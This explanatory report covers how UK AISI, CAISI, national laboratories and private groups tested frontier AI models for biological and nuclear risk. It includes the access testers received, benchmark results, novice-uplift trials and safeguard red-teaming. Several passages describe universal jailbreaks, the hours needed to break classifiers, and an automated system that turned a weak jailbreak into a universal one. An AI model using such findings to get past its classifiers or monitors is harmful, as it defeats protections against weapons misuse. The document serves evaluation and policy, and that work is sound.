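- versions of its models with some of the protections removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitors, the AI models that check conversations for dangerous content
- the option of turning off particular protections, so that testers could examine the others separately.

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, because it would have banned the testers, as it probably would an attacker making the same attempts. Staff from OpenAI and the institute met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what the institute found. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again.

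The reasoning in OpenAI's list comes from the monitors, not from ChatGPT, the model under test. It lets a tester see why a monitor let one request through and blocked another. OpenAI does not mention whether UK AISI could also read ChatGPT's reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get harmful material out of a model. The institutes tested several early versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores, descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists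 of known weaknesses, and detailed content policies that included specific forbidden requests. The company and the institutes were in daily contact at critical periods.

UK AISI's short post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that were not public. The post did not address each item on the companies' lists, so the details depend on the companies' own accounts. Even so, the institute could easily have contradicted a false claim about what it had received.

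CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the researchers also had access to training data. Neither company's post lists training data, and the claim is probably a mistake. Such access would matter for biology, because a tester who knew how many virology papers a company had removed from a model's training data would have a much better idea of which questions to ask.

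The posts are less clear about what CAISI, the American centre, received for biological testing. OpenAI's list concerns UK AISI. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but used it to look for ways an attacker could take over the agent. OpenAI adds that CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but does not list what it provided for that work. Anthropic's post does not distinguish between the two institutes or mention biology, although the company introduced the classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

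In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute said that good testing requires a model with its safeguards removed as well as the one for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tuning through an API, regular technical discussions, the company's own test results and enough time. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both provided models without safeguards, a range of safeguard configurations and regular discussions. Neither company's list mentioned fine-tuning. OpenAI did not mention sharing its own capability results, and Anthropic mentioned "safeguards reports", which may or may not have included such results.

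### Access by model

The table compares access to the 2025 models, according to the two companies' posts, with access to GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. Astra has several rows because its testers received different kinds of access. "Not stated" means the company did not mention the item in its account of that test.

| Model, tester and subject | Time before release | Version | Safeguards-removed model | Model's written reasoning | Classifier outputs | Internal documents | Fine-tuning or weights |
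|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025): UK AISI, biological safeguards | From May; releases in July and August | Prototype safeguards | Yes | Not stated | Monitors' reasoning | Biological misuse policy; safeguard design | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025): CAISI and UK AISI, classifiers | Some access; no number of days | Several early classifiers | Yes | Not stated | Scores | Safeguard design; known weaknesses; content policy | Not stated |
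| GPT-6 Astra (2026): SecureBio, biology | Some access; no number of days | Pre-release | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: UK AISI, alignment and monitorability | "Limited"; no number of days | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: Apollo Research, deception | Three days | Near-final | Not stated | Yes, for two days | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
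| GPT-6 Astra: four private organisations, jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Blocking decisions at each stage | Not stated | Not stated |

SecureBio is the only outside evaluator that OpenAI names in the biology sections of the Astra card. OpenAI credits UK AISI, a British government institute, with testing alignment (whether the model acts as its developers and users intend) and monitorability (how well an observer can detect misbehaviour). It does not claim that the institute checked Astra for biological risk.

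A government may still have tested Astra for biological risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as the national AI safety institutes. A system card may leave out tests that took place, and officials may have asked for the omission. But the public cannot credit a company for a test that neither it nor the government has disclosed.

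### Why companies limit access

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its classifiers and retrain it not to refuse. This is the most serious reason for caution, since a theft during a biosecurity test could create the danger the test was meant to prevent. Deeper access also makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model without stealing the files. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal something about its size and design, which companies treat as trade secrets.

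Charnock and colleagues reply that testers do not need a copy of the weights. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let testers run the deeper analyses through a controlled API, or invite them to work on its premises. These methods are available now, while more elaborate ones, such as sealed computing environments that let two parties work together without seeing each other's secrets, still need to become faster and easier to use. Fear of theft is therefore a stronger reason to withhold the weights than to refuse fine-tuning through an API.

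Companies also worry that a tester could misuse a model with its safeguards removed, that leaked notes on how to defeat a classifier would help an attacker, and that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. Other industries deal with similar problems through non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. UK AISI limits each project to a named list of staff and uses code names for the companies and the tests. A non-disclosure agreement can stop someone from passing on a document, but it is less effective at stopping them from using what they remember about which methods work.

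Testers also have secrets to protect. If a company records the institute's questions, it could train its next model to answer them harmlessly, and the test would lose its value. Some questions may also reflect intelligence about real threats. The institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. Anthropic uses settings that prevent it from storing the content of external evaluations "when eligible", but does not explain which tests are eligible. Without a record of the prompts, a company cannot check what testers asked for, which makes it harder to guard against misuse. Recording who connected and when, but not what they typed, would partly solve this.

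Release schedules are harder to deal with because the delay itself hurts the company. Each extra week of testing may let a competitor launch first, and company staff have to support the testers during the staff's busiest period. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards, which would shorten the negotiations over each test, and a single member of staff to coordinate it. These measures would save some work but would not fit 20 business days of testing into a schedule that has room for five. OpenAI's arrangement with UK AISI in 2025 was more promising because it was not tied to a single launch, so the institute could keep learning about the safeguards between releases instead of starting again with each model.

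Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh its drawbacks, partly because companies already accept outside testing that no law requires. This reasoning is weak because the companies evidently find the present level of access worthwhile but might well reject a more burdensome level.

Their other proposal is to match access to how much a model's abilities have improved. Prompting might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump would call for grey-box access and a step change for white-box access. Companies would then not have to give full access for every release. However, someone would have to judge how much the model had improved before detailed testing began, and under the voluntary agreements that would usually be the company.

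## What the biological tests found and what companies changed

Government tests have produced findings about AI models' biological knowledge and the effectiveness of their safeguards. Most of the changes companies have publicly described followed findings about safeguards.

### From threat model to retest

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and what help they would need. Anthropic uses two in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new one and would otherwise have to recruit one of a few leading specialists. In a CB-1 test, the model might have to explain why a routine experiment failed. In a CB-2 test, it designs RNA sequences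 from a small set of measurements, a task that 57 skilled people have also attempted.

The testers then write questions or tasks that require the relevant skill. One example is ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. In the version OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, each question introduces a serious error into a common protocol, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure.

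Human experts answer the same questions to show whether a model's score of, say, 50% is well below or well above what working biologists get. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience to answer its version of ProtocolQA.

Next, the testers report to the company. If they find a weakness in the safeguards, the company can fix it and the testers can try to break the safeguards again. A high capability score is harder to act on because the knowledge that raised it also helps legitimate biologists. The company usually keeps that knowledge in the model and decides how much protection to put around it.

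### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI jointly tested two models before release. The models were an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The two institutes published their report on Claude four weeks after its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and their report on o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both reports give only the American biology results, and in each UK AISI stated that it was not publishing its own biology findings "at this time".

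US AISI used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research. The table compares the models with experts with PhDs. The models could write and run Python programs for the questions on sequences and cloning, because the experts had also been able to use software.

| Part of LAB-Bench | Questions | Skill | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
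|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better than experts | Weaker |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning how to cut, join and copy DNA | Weaker | Weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Reading figures in biology papers | Weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Reading tables in biology papers | Similar | Similar |

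The models had to answer every question, but the experts could skip some. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the experts the credit they would have earned, on average, by guessing for each skipped question. An expert who skipped 20 questions with four options each would have received five points.

The cloning result is the least certain because it comes from only 33 questions. The standard error, a common measure of how much a result could vary by chance, is about nine percentage points for a score of 50% on 33 questions, compared with about two points on 600 questions.

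Small changes to the set-up greatly affected the results. Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences when it could use software, but significantly worse without it. A tester who had left out the Python tool would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what a customer could do with the model.

US AISI also had o1 answer each cloning question 20 times and graded only its most frequent answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the experts. This method helps when a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. For example, if it picks the right answer in 40% of attempts and each of three wrong answers in 20%, a single attempt is usually wrong, but the most frequent answer is usually right.

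US AISI also turned 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended ones to check whether the models were ruling out wrong options without working out the answer. Scores generally fell, partly because the marking was strict. For example, o1 got no credit for answering 380 when the correct length was 379.

Neither institute reported that Anthropic or OpenAI did anything in response to the biology tests, and both companies released their models. The institutes had not set a score at which a model would need extra protection. The questions covered ordinary research and left out knowledge specific to biological weapons, and US AISI wrote that it was still uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risk.

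### UK AISI's results up to October 2025

UK AISI published the British findings in a different form a year later, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and shows how the best scores rose over time, but it does not compare named models.

UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge, and kept them private. Experts scored 38% on these and 48% on a similar chemistry set. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts in relative terms, which implies a raw score of roughly 23%. Models first beat the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% higher than they did, which implies a raw score of about 61%.

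Models improved even more at troubleshooting, in which someone describes a failed experiment and asks for advice. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions. The best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little above 80%. In mid-2025 models also began to outperform experts at troubleshooting from photographs, such as pictures of bacteria growing in a dish. This matters for the novice in CB-1, who may not know how to describe what went wrong.

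UK AISI also had models write whole protocols. Other AI models scored these out of ten, and a score below five meant at least one essential part was missing. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and UK AISI had some of them checked in a laboratory.

In a separate study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities, and the danger depends heavily on the internet group's success rate, which UK AISI does not give alongside the ratio. If 20% of that group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be 54%. If only 2% had succeeded, it would be about 9%.

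Models did less well at some tasks. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design the whole plasmid and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

These results are stronger evidence than the 2024 joint tests in two respects. The questions were private, so developers could not have trained models on them, and most were not multiple choice. But AI models did much of the marking, and UK AISI says checking the quality of these automatic graders remains a significant part of its work. UK AISI also does not link any of the capability results to a company's decision, and readers cannot do so themselves because it does not name the models.

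### Biology in the 2026 system cards

In 2026, the biology results in system cards came mainly from the companies' own tests and private partners, although readers would expect to find a government's findings about a particular model there.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 through five automated biology tests developed with outside groups such as SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. On SecureBio's virology questions, many of which include images, the model scored 59%, compared with an average of 22% for experts. On two long tasks about acquiring and designing a virus, it scored 0.80 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Anthropic did no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants for this model because it judged that its earlier Mythos 5 was still more capable in this field.

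OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card also includes a long series of the company's own biology tests. It lists the work by CAISI and UK AISI under cybersecurity, and the later Astra card lists UK AISI's work under alignment and monitorability.

Whether a model outperforms PhD biologists depends on the questions and on how the experts' answers are combined. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, every model that OpenAI listed, including GPT-5.5, scored below the experts' 54%. UK AISI had reported that all the leading models it tested in 2025 beat experts at troubleshooting. These findings can both be true because the questions were different and OpenAI compared its models with a consensus of experts, which is probably harder to beat than the average expert. Similarly, o1 did better when 20 of its answers were put to a vote.

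CAISI has tested at least one of Anthropic's models for biological risk. An earlier Anthropic system card lists "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" among its biological results. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy that called for stricter protections than the company then used. Anthropic gave the exercise less than a page in a card of well over 100 pages.

Even a worrying government result might not have changed much in 2026, because the companies already assumed that their models could help novices. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as if it had reached CB-1, although it says this is difficult to establish. In 2025, Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and called the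 decision precautionary.

Government findings could matter more for CB-2, a threshold Anthropic concluded Opus 5 had not crossed. A government test that contradicted that conclusion would put pressure on the company to add protections.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The best-documented cycle of finding flaws, fixing them and retesting is UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards between May and August 2025, though most of the documentation comes from OpenAI. The institute's testers had unusually deep access and looked for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

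They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how the company enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found, and improved it. Other fixes closed gaps in the product's settings that had let harmful material through without triggering a check.

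In response to the findings, OpenAI changed its filters and how it carried out its policy on biological misuse, though it does not mention changing the policy itself. It links only "some" of the reports to each kind of fix, so it is unclear whether every report led to a fix.

OpenAI writes that UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have noticed a real attacker, who would eventually have lost access. This is plausible, but the test could not confirm it because OpenAI had switched off account bans. Whether a real attacker would lose access also depends on how quickly OpenAI acts on warnings and how easily a banned user can return.

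OpenAI does not report how long the testers took to break the safeguards in May and again in August, which would have been a more useful measure. It reports that its wider testing of biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, but that figure measures effort, not how well the safeguards held.

Anthropic describes a similar cycle with CAISI and UK AISI for its classifiers, and lists five examples of what the testers found. It patched or improved its defences in response to three of them. For the fourth, it decided a patch would not be enough and redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. In the fifth, the testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and in September 2025 Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its safeguards.

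Neither company mentions a delayed launch in its account of this work. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while UK AISI was still testing, which suggests that the releases did not depend on a clean result. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if a company had privately moved a launch date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra ties stronger protections to the model's hacking abilities and does not discuss biology.

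### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI has published the kind of measurement that OpenAI left out, though it did not name the models. It timed expert testers as they looked for a universal jailbreak that would get a model to answer questions about biological misuse. On one model, they needed about 10 minutes because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, they had to invent a new attack and needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

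The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release on the findings, describes this as an increase "between model generations". UK AISI compared only two systems and does not say whether they came from the same company, but the phrase makes it sound as if the whole industry had improved. In the same report, UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, while experts needed many hours to jailbreak others. The difference depended mostly on how much work a company had put into its defences.

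Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest. UK AISI often found it much easier to get past the same model's safeguards for other harmful requests, so the seven-hour figure does not represent the model's safeguards as a whole. It also found open-weight models harder to protect.

UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours, which is the main reason to think the improvement is valuable. But it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. On this evidence, the best safeguards delay a skilled attacker and may stop an unskilled one, but they would protect less well if a skilled attacker shared a working jailbreak.

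Like other safeguards tests, this one measures whether a model complies, not whether a novice could use the answers. The result also depends on the testers' skill, so the time may fall if UK AISI hires better testers, even if the model's safeguards have not changed.

### What the two institutes have published

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST did not list them. At least four of the centre's evaluations are public. Two are the joint tests of the American models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The others cover Chinese models. One from September 2025 assessed DeepSeek models, and a later one assessed GLM-5.2.

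The total may not include the evaluations of Chinese models. NIST gave the figure when describing evaluations under its agreements with developers, and DeepSeek has no known agreement. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, after the announcement. If the total covers only work under agreements, the two joint tests make up less than 5% of it. The true share could be higher if the centre has published other results, and the companies mention some further tests in their system cards.

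Because of this pattern, readers cannot learn what the centre concluded about the biological abilities of the models that American companies sell now. Its detailed public results on American models, such as how o1 did at reading DNA sequences, date from 2024, before most of the improvement that UK AISI later measured.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first test results in May 2024, after testing publicly available models in areas including chemistry and biology. It had already tested one model before the model's release, but gave no results for it. UK AISI says that before the trends report, it had shared its findings mainly within government and with companies. It is more open about hacking, and has published a hacking evaluation of a named model, GPT-5.5. Treating the two areas differently is reasonable if biological findings are more dangerous to reveal, but it means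 buyers and legislators cannot compare companies on biology.

### Secrecy and reporting standards

Testers have good reasons to keep parts of a biology test secret, besides keeping the questions out of models' training data. A question may reveal which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, and a good answer may explain how to get past one. A malicious user might also use a list of the most helpful models to choose one, or could learn how to break an unrepaired safeguard from a report on it. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

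These reasons apply most strongly to the questions, the answers and the methods of attack, and less strongly to the number of questions, the experts' average, the model's score and the company's response. The 2024 joint reports fully described the design of the biology test and the comparison with experts, though US AISI could do this easily because its questions were already public and concerned ordinary research.

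UK AISI's trends report is better evidence that a summary can be safe to publish, because its questions were unpublished and some of its tasks were dangerous. Private testers have published more. SecureBio released a pre-release model's scores on its virology and molecular biology tests, and reported that the model outperformed every expert on the virology test. It gave only general descriptions of the subjects tested, such as common laboratory techniques and troubleshooting.

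In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting AI evaluations, starting with chemical and biological tests. Under it, companies should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, and how they tried to bring out its full ability. They should also report the model's score, the human baseline, and how the results affected their conclusions about risk. The standard does not require them to publish dangerous test questions.

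STREAM covers the reports that companies write about their models, but a government institute could use much the same format. For example, the institute might report that a model without safeguards scored 61% on 280 private questions, that experts scored 38%, and that the company then retrained a classifier. For tests of safeguards, it could also report how many hours testers needed to get past them before and after the fix. If a weakness was still open, the institute could wait to publish until the company had fixed it, as security researchers commonly do with software.

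Some results would still have to stay secret, for instance if the topics tested revealed what intelligence agencies knew about a particular group. Even then, an institute could usually disclose that it had tested a model for biological risk, when it did so, and whether the company changed anything before release.

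## Biology tests with US national laboratories

CAISI, UK AISI and the AI companies do most of their biology testing on computers. A person who wanted to make a pathogen would also need hands-on laboratory skills, such as measuring millionths of a litre of liquid, keeping cells free of stray bacteria and noticing when a dish of cells looks unhealthy. Biologists call these skills tacit knowledge because people learn them by practice and find them hard to write down.

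High scores on written questions are weak evidence that a model could help a beginner produce a virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). Testing whether o3 could help a beginner requires putting beginners in a laboratory, giving only some of them the model, and comparing the results.

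People also do worse with a model than the model does alone, even on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. But on SecureBio's virology questions, the novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models.

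### OpenAI and Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a laboratory study on 10 July 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), experts and novices would carry out and troubleshoot a safe protocol as a stand-in for work that could be dangerous. The tasks might include putting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. The researchers would measure how much OpenAI's GPT-4o increased participants' accuracy and the share of tasks they completed.

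GPT-4o could handle images and speech as well as text. A novice who didn't know the name of a piece of equipment could point a camera at it and ask what to do next. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) noted that earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" but had used only written tasks and text. The laboratory's own announcement mentioned only experts as participants, although it gave the risk from non-experts as a reason for the study.

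Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported that the first task was to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin. The Los Alamos scientists published their results as a preprint in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement. Their pilot study had ten participants, all laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT. They had three days to insert a piece of DNA into the bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

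Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, and two of the five without it. This difference is far too small to show that ChatGPT helped. If five of the ten would have succeeded whatever tools they had, a random split would put at least three of those five in the ChatGPT group half the time. The scientists did not claim a reliable effect. They argued that such studies should record in detail how people use AI rather than aim for a single yes-or-no answer.

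Their observations were more informative than the success rates. ChatGPT made up details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused the volunteers. Some found that it interrupted them too often, and some had trouble setting up the camera to show their work. OpenAI had expected speech and vision to speed up learning, but in this pilot they also hindered the volunteers.

The published study had no expert group, so the expert part of OpenAI's plan seems to have no public result. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, still called the preprint valuable because most discussion of AI in biology treats uplift as a benchmark score.

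Five months before the preprint, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described the work more confidently, claiming that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", for good or malicious purposes. A difference of one person is weak support for that claim. The laboratory paid for the study from its internal research fund, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help.

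### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from a much larger trial that was not run by a national laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

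The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the classifiers could not have limited the AI group's performance.

Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The virus in the trial cannot reproduce on its own. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

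The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The table combines this result with the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
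| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The group with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

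People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

Active Site, a nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial. One of the senior authors also works at METR. Funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the design and operations.

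The companies therefore had some influence over a study of their own products. But the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the sessions ended, although they still did not know the group assignments. The government's visible role was small. Active Site had advisers from government, and the random assignment used numbers published by NIST.

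### What an uplift of 1.4 means

Because so few people completed the core tasks, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability, according to the model, that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

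A figure of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. If 10% of novices succeeded at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14% would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from about 7% to 26%. AI might have slightly lowered the success rate, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it.

The statistical model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helped at least a little. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gave novices no uplift, but the 1.4 is not an established effect either. The upper end of the interval is the more useful result because it makes a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, improbable for these novices and these AI models.

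The trial was too small to narrow the range much further. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The rates they saw were much lower, and they calculated that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12%.

The 5.2% and 6.6% figures do not estimate how many malicious novices would succeed. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by letting participants do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But a determined attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks and could ask other people for help, which the participants could not.

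### Why the trial does not settle the question for 2026 models

Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Whether the result still applies depends heavily on why AI helped so little. Newer models could help much more if the advice was the problem, but better advice would change little if the novices lacked the manual skills to carry it out.

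There is good evidence that the models' advice was at least part of the reason they didn't uplift novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

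The results across tasks also suggest that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If it had been, AI would probably have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells. But AI seemed to help participants grow cells, which depends on careful technique, and did not help them assemble DNA, which depends mostly on having the information to pick the right fragments and reagents. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

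Practical skill still mattered. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. People who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells. The models' mistakes may also have done more harm because novices could not recognise them. If so, more accurate models would help novices more than experts.

More accurate written advice does not show that novices would finish more of the work. Only another trial could show whether they do with 2026 models, and nobody appears to have published one. Its designers would also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with software that lets it plan and use other tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that such software can make a model more capable. Participants in the 2025 trial used ordinary chatbots.

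Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial as models improve, but companies release models faster than anyone can run eight-week experiments on them. The Los Alamos scientists concluded that testing every release this way was not viable. They proposed running a few large experiments to find the exact points at which AI helps people, then using cheap automated tests to check those points in each new model. This would be a considerable improvement on ordinary question sets, although the automated tests could miss kinds of help that the original experiments had not revealed.

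### Other laboratories, and laboratories as customers

Little is public about biology testing at the other national laboratories, despite the TRAINS Taskforce and Biden's 2024 request for a pilot of classified biology tests. Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest do not appear to have published a study of whether a company's chatbot helps people do dangerous biology. They may have done classified work, in which case officials could know much more about 2026 models than the published trials show.

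In much of the publicised work between AI companies and the laboratories, the laboratories use the companies' models for their own research rather than testing them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia. That July, Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff.

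A test measures the model itself, and the company may not like the result. A laboratory that buys access uses the model as a tool to study something else. A Livermore biologist who uses Claude to analyse proteins, for example, may notice that it makes mistakes, but her work doesn't measure uplift because she has no comparison group and already has the training that a novice lacks.

Announcements often combine risk testing with promotion of the models' beneficial uses. OpenAI's announcement of the Los Alamos study also described how the drug company Moderna used its technology in clinical trials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) mentioned the Los Alamos work and also promoted the use of the company's models for biodefense. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at the time that the company wanted to do more with the national laboratories and would explore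 using "the technology itself" against people who try to misuse AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. That could be valuable for defense, but it would not measure how much the same technology helps an attacker.

By 2025 Los Alamos was testing OpenAI's models and preparing to use one for its own research. A laboratory that relies on a company's models has some reason to stay on good terms with it. There is no sign that this incentive affected the pilot study, which openly described ChatGPT's mistakes, but it is a reason to publish the full results of such tests.

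## The NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear questions

The Los Alamos pilot produced observations about how novices use a chatbot. The NNSA's work with Anthropic also led to a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

### From red-teaming to a classifier

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, four months before Anthropic signed its memorandum with the American institute and six months before Biden told the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risk. Axios revealed the work in November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. By then the NNSA was running a pilot programme that also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to last until February 2025.

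NNSA staff tried to get Claude to help with developing a nuclear weapon. They worked in a Top Secret environment that Anthropic set up through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. Testers can't lawfully type classified questions into an ordinary chatbot, because the company would receive them. In a Top Secret system, they can ask those questions and check the answers against classified information. But Anthropic learns only what the NNSA decides to share.

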